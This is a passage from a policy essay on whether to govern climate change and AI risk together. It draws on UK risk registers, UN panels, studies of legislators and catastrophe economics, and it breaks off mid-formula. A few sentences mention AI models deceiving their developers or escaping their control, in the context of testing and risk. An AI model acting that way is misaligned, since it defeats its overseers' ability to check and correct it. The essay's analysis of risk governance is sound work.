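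This may reflect what governments want from the Dialogue. In consultations that began in January 2026, they ranked capacity-building first, whereas most other groups chose safety, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computers, data and skills to develop and govern AI themselves. Many governments at the UN therefore seem to see AI mainly as a development issue. Advocates who want them to treat it as a catastrophic risk alongside climate change would first have to change that view.

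The Dialogue may produce something more definite in 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its next co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027, which the General Assembly may also use to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Climate negotiators also disagree, but they work under a treaty that does not come up for renewal.

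### How risk registers sort dangers

National governments also separate climate change and AI when they list risks. British officials assess the most serious risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, a lead department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form the event could take. It then estimates the event's likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, and expert panels review the result, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

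The scenario officials choose for a risk can matter as much as the score they give it. Before Covid-19, they based their pandemic scenario on influenza. They have since extended their planning to all five routes by which diseases spread.

The time limit can also delay action on a risk until it is too late to prevent the damage. Suppose the sea is rising steadily and will overtop a city's flood barrier in 15 years, causing 50 billion of damage. A new barrier would take 12 years to build, so work must start by year 3. Officials who look only five years ahead will give the failure a zero probability and rank it below a storm with a 5% chance of causing 1 billion of damage (an expected cost of 50 million). The failure will enter the five-year window and jump to the top of the register in year 10, seven years after construction should have begun.

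The UK Government tried to fill this gap in July 2025 by publishing its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers slow pressures that wear down the country's economy, security or way of life. The National Risk Register still covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The analysis groups 26 chronic risks under seven themes. Climate change comes under the environmental theme, along with biodiversity loss, pollution and competition for critical minerals. AI comes under technology and cyber security, along with cyber threats and the dominance of global technology companies.

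The analysis covers both climate change and AI, but it produces no common score to help ministers choose between them. It used workshops and scenarios to explore how each risk might develop, because estimates of probability and impact were considered less suitable for systemic, enduring risks. It also mapped which risks were likely to affect each other. This is a reasonable way to study slow change, but a finance minister could learn from it that AI may worsen cyberattacks and that climate change worsens floods without learning which should get more funding.

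Climate change also affects the acute register indirectly. The January 2025 register classes it as a driver of chronic risk that can make floods and wildfires more frequent and severe, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*. Officials can therefore score a flood without scoring the warming that makes it more likely. This may be accurate enough for the next five years, because five more years of warming change the odds of a flood only slightly. But scoring this way is a poor guide to the case for cutting emissions, since most of the benefit comes later.

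AI is harder to place in this system because it can cause both slow and sudden harm. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office discussed it under "longer term challenges", mentioning jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes. That heading suits a gradual loss of jobs much better than it suits that month's Hugging Face break-in. An AI agent attacking a hospital's computers would be an acute emergency, which officials could assess using their usual two-to-five-year horizon.

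The Cabinet Office refreshed the register in 2026 but still relied on the 2025 analysis for chronic risks. Ministers have promised a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Five years is a normal interval for a national climate assessment but a very long one for AI. The existing edition predates the AI incidents of 2026.

Britain is setting up a separate Cabinet committee on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham will chair, according to "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will also use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

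An AI committee under the prime minister should bring AI more attention, but unless its remit extends to other dangers, its members will mostly compare one AI measure with another. Another government committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), already considers several catastrophic risks, but it has a different chair. Ministers could therefore raise AI's priority considerably without discussing what it should get relative to flood defences or disease surveillance.

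### Costs and rivalry between states

Climate policy and AI policy have mostly different opponents, such as oil producers for climate and AI developers for AI. An advocate of AI testing has little reason to take on the oil industry as well. Data centres create some overlap, because their demand for electricity gives AI companies a stake in energy policy, but the companies' main interest there is getting power quickly.

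The IPCC and the AI panel also face objections from different governments. The four countries that most loudly favour a slower IPCC timetable have not been the main critics of the AI panel. When the United States opposed the AI panel, its representative told the General Assembly that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". A single panel on climate change and AI would probably have to overcome both sets of objections before it could publish anything.

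Rivalry could divide AI governance further. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Wyckoff (2026) reports that China has ambitions to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. The UN panel cannot advise on military uses, which are among those governments are most likely to compete over, because its founding resolution limits it to civilian uses. Negotiators may have had to accept that limit to get any panel at all.

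### How AI became partisan in American states

Party politics gives American advocates another reason to keep AI separate from climate change. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was still new to most of them. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and followed four pieces of AI regulation through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, but the respondents were broadly typical of state legislators, though Republicans were overrepresented.

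About 65% of respondents at the time thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Large majorities of both parties considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about how to regulate AI. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry.

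A 2019 Idaho bill set rules for software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its supporters first presented it as a protection against racial bias. When opponents disputed that such bias existed, the supporters dropped the requirement to show that the software was unbiased but kept the requirement to make its workings public. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

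Agreement can weaken as rules get stricter, as it did in Illinois. In 2019, with support from both parties, the state required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. One Republican defended it as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

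Jacobson and colleagues call the strategy behind such successes "subsystem shopping". AI did not yet have its own policy subsystem, or specialist community, so advocates could choose the existing one where they expected the least resistance, and present AI as a question of privacy or transparency instead of racial justice. This opportunity mainly exists while an issue is new. The researchers argue that since 2022, AI has become tied to issues that the parties already fight over, lobbyists have become better organised, and legislators have moved on to stricter rules.

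Two Colorado laws suggest that the choice of witnesses may also matter. In 2021 state legislators voted along party lines to regulate insurers' use of AI. Insurance groups and civil rights groups testified on opposite sides, and no academics appeared. A 2022 law restricting facial recognition won more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance law, after six academics testified or sent evidence in favour. However, the facial recognition law mainly restricted police and public schools, while the insurance law regulated private companies. Republicans might have been more willing to support the facial recognition law whoever testified.

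Jacobson and colleagues list environmental regulation among the issues on which Democrats and Republicans already have clear, competing positions. This suggests that if advocates presented AI safety as part of the same cause as cutting emissions, some Republicans who would have supported an AI bill might treat it as another environmental bill. The study did not test this, because it did not include any bill that combined AI with climate policy. The risk would be smaller in a country where the main parties agree on climate change.

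It may also be shrinking in the United States, since AI has become more partisan and there is less agreement to protect. The cases studied were all bills that became law, so they may make compromise look easier than it was. Advocates elsewhere could have reframed their bills in the same way and still lost.

### When specialisation works and when it leaves gaps

The main argument for separate institutions is that climate change and AI require different work. Someone who knows how to strengthen an electricity grid is unlikely to know how to test whether an AI model can deceive its developers. Britain gives each risk to a lead department because that department's staff have the expertise, contacts and powers to deal with it. A single ministry for both climate change and AI would still need separate teams.

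Separate institutions can also keep problems in one field from affecting the other. While governments argued over the IPCC's timetable and budget in 2026, the AI panel published two assessments. If one panel had covered both subjects, a dispute about when to publish climate reports could have delayed the brief on the Hugging Face break-in. That panel might also have had to choose between an annual cycle that is too short for climate science and a six-year cycle that is far too long for AI.

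These are good arguments for leaving research, regulation and day-to-day policy with specialists, but much weaker arguments against comparing risks. Climate specialists can explain what a flood barrier would achieve, and AI specialists can do the same for a model-testing team, but neither group is well placed to judge which should get the money. If nobody above them makes that comparison, each budget will tend to follow last year's.

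Risks can also interact in ways that no single department expects. Suppose attackers use AI agents to disable part of the electricity grid during a heatwave. The technology department may have planned for the attack assuming hospitals would be working normally, and the health department for the heat assuming the power would stay on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers environmental effects as one of its seven subjects, according to its *Preliminary Report*, and Britain's chronic risks analysis maps some interactions between risks. Neither makes anyone responsible for preparing for the combined emergency.

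The UK Government accepted part of this criticism in its response to the Covid-19 public inquiry, agreeing that the centre of government needs a stronger and more directive role in risks that affect the whole system, such as pandemics and national power cuts. Lead departments keep their responsibilities, but the Cabinet Office now helps to chair the boards for some catastrophic risks and can take problems to the National Security Council (Resilience). This keeps the specialists in place while letting ministers consider risks together. The new AI committee could weaken the arrangement if it takes AI out of those discussions. In the heatwave example, the AI committee, the resilience council and the energy department would each have some claim to lead, and ministers would need to have chosen between them before the power cut.

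## How the wording of a risk changes policymakers' response

Advocates can rarely choose which ministry handles a risk, but they can choose how to describe it. A frame is a description of a problem that singles out what is at stake, who is responsible and what should be done. For example, an adviser could present a team of AI testers as consumer protection or as insurance against a global catastrophe. "Global catastrophic risk" is a cross-cutting frame, meaning it covers several risks at once. Adopting such a frame is the cheapest way to bundle risks because it needs no new office or budget.

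### Emails to American legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email every office about AI policy and invite legislators to a webinar that December.

Each office received one of six versions of an email at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff wrote each of these in two frames, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and society. One story described growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

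The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. Stories therefore worked at least as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical and economic frames attracted equal interest, regardless of party.

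These are relative increases. If 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had engaged, about 128 of every 1,000 would have engaged after receiving expert information and 134 after receiving a story. Some of the increase may also have come from what the emails offered. A fact sheet or an account of a wrongful arrest gives an aide more reason to click than a think tank's website does, whatever the aide thinks about AI.

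Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall. So did offices in states that had not yet passed any AI legislation, perhaps because they had more to learn. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources may need the information most but are the hardest for advocates to reach.

The result for frames may not last. Jacobson and colleagues ask whether AI policy will become more polarised. If it does, a story about facial recognition and wrongful arrest might appeal more to one party than the other. The experiment shows that legislators were open to more than one way of thinking about AI, but it didn't test how they would react to an email about human extinction, because neither frame was about catastrophic risk.

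Stories may help with other subjects too. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes research at Penn State on how researchers can use email to share their expertise on complex topics such as substance use. Relying on stories could put long-term risks at a disadvantage, because an advocate can tell the story of a man in a police cell but not of the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened.

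### From a click to a public position

A click is a small sign of attention. It does not show that an office has made AI a higher priority, let alone that it would spend more on AI. An aide can read the fact sheet and still recommend voting against an AI bill.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments on whether lobbying changes what legislators publicly support. The experiments ran in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, on real bills and budget items about veterans and higher education. In each one, a lobbyist gave policy information to randomly selected legislators. None found a significant effect on legislators' positions.

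In one of the experiments, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's own staff gave others the same information. The staff member's briefings made legislators about 4 percentage points more likely to sign on as sponsors of a bill. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, although he knew many legislators and met 22 of the 24 assigned to him.

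The other three experiments are weaker evidence. In them, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators by email to tweet support for higher education spending. No legislator in either group tweeted in the last experiment, so it could hardly have detected a difference. Some legislators may also have supported the spending but seen no reason to say so on Twitter.

If AI is similar, who delivers a warning may matter more than how it is worded. A warning about catastrophic risk might persuade a committee chair if it came from the committee's own analyst, but have little effect if a campaign group sent the same text. But Camp and colleagues compared only one staff member with one campaigner, so personal differences between the two could explain part of the result.

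Information can change policy when the remedy is cheap and simple. In *How Research Affects Policy*, researchers told mayors in Brazil about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their cities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. A mayor can send a letter within weeks and soon see whether revenue rises. The benefits of AI testing are much harder to observe, so telling policymakers about research on it would probably be less effective.

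### Competing frames in Congress

Politicians also choose frames of their own. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024), who co-wrote the email study, examined which frames members of the US Congress used for AI between 2017 and 2019, and whether they took them from the public. He used keywords to sort 1,477 tweets by members of Congress and about 4.9 million by the public into three frames. The innovation frame presented AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame was about its social and ethical effects, and the competition frame was about rivalry with other countries, mainly China. A tweet could use more than one frame.

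At the start of 2017, almost none of Congress's tweets about AI used the ethics frame. By the end of 2019, about half did, making it more common than the innovation frame. The share using the competition frame grew from almost zero to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame grew only from 5 or 6% of AI tweets to 8%, so members of Congress were probably not just copying the public's tweets.

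Schiff then tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, or 22% above their average. Tweets with the innovation frame rose by 20%. Those with the ethics and competition frames rose by 13% and 4%, but these increases could be due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not specifically on ethics.

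The evidence for a difference between ethics and innovation is weak. Members of Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week, so a real influence would have been hard to detect, and 13% is not far below 20%. People who use an AI hashtag are also unlikely to represent the public. A major news story could also have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week, though a separate analysis using earlier weeks' tweets gave similar results.

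More talk about ethics did not necessarily lead to policy. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, another article on the American agenda, found a striking level of attention to AI ethics but also institutional constraints on what agencies could do about it. A frame can become common in speeches and tweets well before anyone has a workable proposal for acting on it.

Both of Schiff's studies cover the years before ChatGPT. He notes that "AI safety" has since become a common frame of its own. Governments have held summits and founded institutes under that name. Measuring how often politicians now use this frame, and whether the public influences them when they do, would require newer data.

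### What officials think of "global catastrophic risk"

The best evidence on a cross-cutting frame comes from interviews. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology, and they worked for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society groups or companies.

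Several people blamed short-term incentives for the neglect of catastrophic risks, but one thought lack of time could matter just as much, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". If so, officials may neglect a risk almost by accident, and an advocate could help by making it easier to understand and act on, without changing anyone's values.

Interviewees also disliked very general discussion. One leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in general terms, and another interviewee dismissed grand new systems, expecting disputes between agencies to defeat them. People dealing with specific problems tended to turn quickly from distant threats to what they could achieve by expanding existing programmes. This is a difficulty for a frame that covers AI, pandemics and climate change together, because the more risks it includes, the less specific it can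 be about immediate action.

The interviewees had mixed feelings about the term "global catastrophic risk". One said that it "scares" senior leaders and would seem "too far out" to officials who work on reducing risk, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, which means planning for unlikely but extreme outcomes. Many officials already do this. Another hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

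These two disagreed less than they might seem to, because the second described a hope for the future, which implies that the term still put generals off in 2020. They differed mainly over whether advocates should use words that officials already accept or try to make new ones respectable. The second approach has had some success, since the US Congress defined both global catastrophic and existential risk in law in 2022. But this does not show that officials now respond well to the terms in a meeting.

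Wording that gets policymakers' attention may also fail to secure funding. One interviewee described a health ministry asking the treasury to fund "preparedness". Treasury officials would want to know specifically what that meant and what return it would bring, and the term has no standard definition for budgeting. "Catastrophic risk reduction" would raise the same questions. In the imaginary government with 300 million to spend, the AI unit would probably have a better chance of getting money from the finance ministry if it asked for 40 million to hire a stated number of engineers.

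Small changes in the wording of an official document can still affect spending. An interviewee who worked to influence legislators told Nathan and Hyams about persuading a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The interviewee and the aide changed a short passage in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research, although the interviewee said the member did not really care about the issue. The wording mattered in this case because it instructed an agency to spend money, and only the aide had to be persuaded.

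Nathan and Hyams argue that officials and researchers should treat the governance of catastrophic risks as one problem. People working on different technologies were sceptical of existing arrangements and described similar obstacles, such as short-term incentives and weak international cooperation. If the obstacles are the same, general reforms might reduce several risks at once.

This is a better argument for shared institutions than for a shared label. A legislature could address short-term incentives by setting up one committee to examine all long-term risks, while advocates continued to talk to each department about its own problem. The interviews also leave out climate officials. Nathan and Hyams observe that senior decision-makers have long accepted climate science without acting decisively, so convincing officials that a risk is real may do little to remove the other obstacles. They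 interviewed only 16 people, whom they found through contacts and recommendations, and do not claim that their findings apply to policymakers in general.

### Testing AI messages on the public

Advocates can also try to reach officials indirectly, by getting voters to demand action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

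In October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might give every message four out of five.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. Most groups ranked it last or second-last of the six themes, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test did not cover these explanations.

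The method only compares messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to contact their representatives. The results also depend on the particular messages. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Three differently worded messages about extinction might also have done better.

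The researchers come from campaign and policy organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have a reason to find out which messages work. But they had also based much of their case against existential messages on earlier research. An independent test with more messages per theme would be more convincing, especially now that the AI incidents of 2026 have made loss of control less abstract.

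People can find a message uninspiring and still take the risk seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people more likely to believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Messages about existential risk may therefore be better at changing what people believe than at getting them to act.

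Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. But changing the wording to win more support may also change which policy people support. Voters who worry about jobs may ask for retraining or limits on automation, neither of which would stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

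### Reframing climate change

Researchers have studied the wording of climate policy for longer, with mixed results. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested whether people would support emission cuts more if they read about technological innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health instead of lower climate risks. In two survey experiments with 1,675 participants in total, none of these benefits clearly raised support.

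In *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies* (2022), Niheer Dasandi and co-authors surveyed about 7,500 people in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for climate policies was higher when the text people read had a positive tone, described effects on the whole world, and focused on health or the environment.

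The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The environment, which is close to the conventional reason for climate policy, was among the most effective themes in the second study. Both results are therefore compatible with the view that advocates gain little by talking about something other than climate change. The larger study could also detect smaller effects, and it varied several features of the text at once, including tone and scale.

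The success of the global frame is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to present risks as threats to all humanity, but a message about climate change's worldwide effects still concerns a single familiar problem. Neither study grouped climate change with AI or pandemics, so neither shows how people would respond to one appeal covering all three.

### Do officials respond like the public?

Testing messages on the public is cheap, so advocates would benefit if the messages that worked best there also worked on officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer found some support for this idea in experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians and civil servants. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after a correction for the large number of tests.

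Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the treatments behind this reassuring figure had no detectable effect on either group. The similar responses are therefore weak evidence that the two groups would respond alike to a treatment that did have an effect.

They removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, which left 90. The public responded significantly to only 28 of these treatments, and the two groups differed in 12 of the 28 (43%). The elites responded significantly to 30, and the groups differed in 19 of those (63%). These higher percentages are probably somewhat exaggerated, because selecting treatments with a clear effect on elites favours those where chance made the elites' response look unusually strong, which also makes the gap between the groups look larger. Guntermann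 and Lenz caution that the numbers are small.

Officials have reasons to respond differently from voters to a warning about AI. They may know more about the subject, and their job usually covers only part of it. An official who is moved by a message about children may still have to ask which department would pay, whereas voters can sign a petition without having to take the money from another programme.

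Even if a message works on the public, officials may not notice. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If officials made the same mistake about AI, they might wrongly assume that voters would oppose an international agreement on it.

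### Showing officials several risks at once

An advocate can change both the words that describe a risk and what officials compare it with. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. The sample was 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

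When a programme's impact doubled, the employees valued it only 33% more. Someone who would pay 30 million for a programme that helped 10,000 people would pay only about 40 million for one that helped 20,000. Toma and Bell then tested two aids, one that showed two programmes side by side and one that converted impact into an annual cost per person affected. On average, the aids raised the increase in value from 33% to about 53%, so the person in this example would pay about 46 million for the larger programme.

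Members of the public were less sensitive to impact at first, valuing a programme only 21% more when its impact doubled. Seeing two programmes side by side raised that figure by 25 percentage points, and the cost calculation raised it by 17, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*. Part of the problem seems to be that people find it hard to turn complicated information into a single value, and a second programme gives them something to compare the first with.

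This suggests that bundling could make officials pay more attention to what each programme would achieve, but that would not necessarily help AI programmes win funding. An official who sees a flood barrier that would protect 200,000 homes next to an AI testing team with no comparable estimate might cut an AI bid they would have approved on its own. The employees also chose amounts for imaginary programmes and had no departmental budget to defend.

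None of these experiments asked officials to consider climate change and AI together. The closest template for such an experiment would be *What policymakers want* (2026). *What policymakers want* showed policymakers tables describing two programmes and asked which, if either, they would recommend for pilot testing or full use. It randomly varied details such as cost and the size of the supporting study to measure how much each detail affected policymakers' choices.

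A similar experiment could ask budget officials and legislators about flood defences, AI testing and road repairs. Half the participants would see the three programmes one at a time and half would see them together. Within each half, a random selection would read that floods and AI failures are both "global catastrophic risks", and the rest would see no common label. Everyone would state the most they would pay for each programme and then divide a fixed budget between all three. The facts about each programme would be the same in all four groups, so any differences between the groups would come from the label or from seeing the programmes together.

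The researchers needed to include road repairs, which have nothing to do with catastrophes, to see whether the label attracts new money to long-term risks or merely moves money between them. If officials could divide the money only between floods and AI, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and the label could never increase their combined total.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. With 192 participants split into four groups of 48, the margin of error when comparing two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would be about 20 percentage points. Few changes in wording have effects that large. Asking each participant about many pairs of programmes would help, as would running the experiment in several countries. An email experiment on 7,300 legislative offices could reduce the margin to about 3 points, but it would mostly measure clicks.

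Researchers could combine the two approaches by working with a legislature's own budget staff, whom legislators may trust more than lobbyists. The staff would send some legislators separate briefings on climate change and AI and send others a joint briefing with the same content. The researchers would compare which bills and budget amendments the two groups sponsored over the following year.

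## The economics of weighing several catastrophes together

Showing officials several programmes at once can change how much they value each one, and economists and decision theorists have asked whether it should. In one model, preventing a catastrophe changes how rich a society is, and therefore how much it gains from preventing the next. In another, any of several catastrophes could end humanity, so surviving one helps only if people also survive the rest. Both models imply that a government can choose badly if it plans for each danger separately, but they differ on how one danger affects the case for tackling another.

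### Prevention that changes the whole economy

Governments often approve a project if its benefit exceeds its cost. This works for a dam, because one dam hardly changes a country's total consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that the same test can fail for global catastrophes, because preventing them could noticeably change total consumption.

Economists can measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption that a society would give up, now and in the future, to avoid it. The cost is the share that society would have to give up.

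Their simplest example has two periods, today and later, and consumption is 1 in each if nothing goes wrong. Two catastrophes will certainly happen before the later period unless society averts them. Each halves later consumption, so together they reduce it to 0.25. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, and total welfare is the undiscounted sum of the two. Under this formula, a loss lowers welfare more when people have less. A fall in consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare by one point, and a further fall to 0.25 lowers it by two.

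Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption in both periods.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting exactly one catastrophe. Averting the second would add about 0.10 to later consumption but take about 0.23 from today's.

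Society's willingness to pay to avert one of two catastrophes depends on whether the other remains. If it does, society would pay up to 40% of consumption, because averting one catastrophe at no cost would raise welfare from −5 to −3, and giving up 40% of consumption would bring it back to −5. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay 33% to avert it. It would pay 60% to avert both, which is less than twice the 40% it would pay to avert just one of them.

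Suppose a climate ministry could avert one of these catastrophes and an AI ministry the other. If each assumes that the other catastrophe will happen, each finds a benefit of 40% and a cost of 35%, so both act and welfare is −4.73. If each ignores the other catastrophe, the benefit is only 33%, so neither acts and welfare is −5, the worst result. The ministries have to coordinate to reach −4.62.

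The example also shows that discovering a new danger doesn't necessarily weaken the case for tackling an old one. A government unaware of the AI catastrophe would pay 33% to avert the climate one. After learning about AI, it should still pay 33% if it averts the AI catastrophe, and 40% if it doesn't, because climate losses would hurt people more if AI had already made them poorer. Martin and Pindyck (2020) found the same effect with more realistic numbers in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They estimate that society would give up 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because it also faces a risk of severe economic contractions.

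No government is considering giving up 35% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, but spending on AI risk could become large enough to matter in this way. The economist Charles Jones (2025) found in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that most of the scenarios he considered would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk, even if future generations were given no weight. Standard estimates of the value of a life imply that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. If that risk were spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending worked.

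The imaginary government has only 300 million to divide. Its choice between flood defences and AI testers would barely affect national consumption, so it can ignore this problem. It still has to compare the bids because it cannot afford them all.

### Why averting the worst catastrophe first can be wrong

Martin and Pindyck also built a fuller model in which catastrophes strike at random and can happen repeatedly. They summarise its main result as "benefits add, costs multiply". To apply it, an analyst first converts each catastrophe's willingness to pay, w, and cost, τ, into units of welfare:

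B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Here η is risk aversion, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It was 2 in the two-period example. Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…]

where the sum and the product include only the catastrophes it averts. If it averts none, V is 1.

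Suppose society faces one large catastrophe and two smaller ones, and η is 2. Society would pay up to 50% of consumption to avert the large one, and averting it would cost 33%, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Society would pay up to 37.5% to avert each smaller one, and averting each would cost 20%, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each.

| Catastrophes averted | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
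| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. If it started there and kept averting more as long as V rose, it would avert one of the smaller catastrophes too and stop with V at 1.39. It would do better to avert only the two smaller ones. Averting both costs 36% of consumption, slightly more than averting the large one, but the combined benefit is 1.2 instead of 1.

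Each catastrophe that society averts raises the threshold for averting another. The next is worth averting only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B/K, exceeds 1 plus the total benefit of those already averted. After society has averted both smaller catastrophes, the threshold is 2.2, so the large one, with a B/K of 2, is not worth averting.

No general shortcut identifies the best set of catastrophes to avert. An analyst can rule out any catastrophe that costs at least as much to avert as society would pay, but may have to check every combination of the rest, which means 128 combinations if seven remain.

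Many small catastrophes can cause the same problem as a few large ones. If society would pay 2% of consumption to avert each catastrophe on a long list, and each costs 1.5% to avert, it should avert only 17 of them when η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, and only six when η is 4.

Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven real dangers: a deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They assumed that a climate catastrophe would happen about once every 250 years, reduce consumption by around 20%, and cost 4% of consumption to avert. With η at 2, society should avert all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The benefit of averting each omitted catastrophe still exceeded the cost.

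Climate moves up the ranking as risk aversion (η) increases, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses. Willingness to pay rises from 4.8% to 18% for climate, but only from 4.7% to 7.9% for bioterrorism, which is more frequent and much less damaging in the model. Martin and Pindyck regard η as a choice for policymakers, so two policymakers who agree on all the facts could reasonably choose different priorities.

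These results are a poor guide to actual climate policy. Martin and Pindyck call their inputs speculative, and they assumed a constant yearly chance of a climate catastrophe, although that chance is more likely to rise. Their list of catastrophes did not include AI.

Governments can also usually reduce a risk without eliminating it. Martin and Pindyck therefore let society choose how far to reduce each risk, and found that the choices still affected one another. Partial measures can be good value. If society would pay 40% of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe and η is 2, it would pay 25% to halve its likelihood.

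### Dividing a budget to survive several risks

In Martin and Pindyck's main model, people live through each catastrophe but have less afterwards. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, considered catastrophes that would each end humanity. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each.

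Suppose a government divides a fixed budget between several such risks. For each risk, s is the chance of surviving it without new spending, and a is the amount by which that chance would rise if the whole budget went to it. If a risk receives a share v of the budget, the chance of surviving it is s + av. The chance of surviving everything is

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)…

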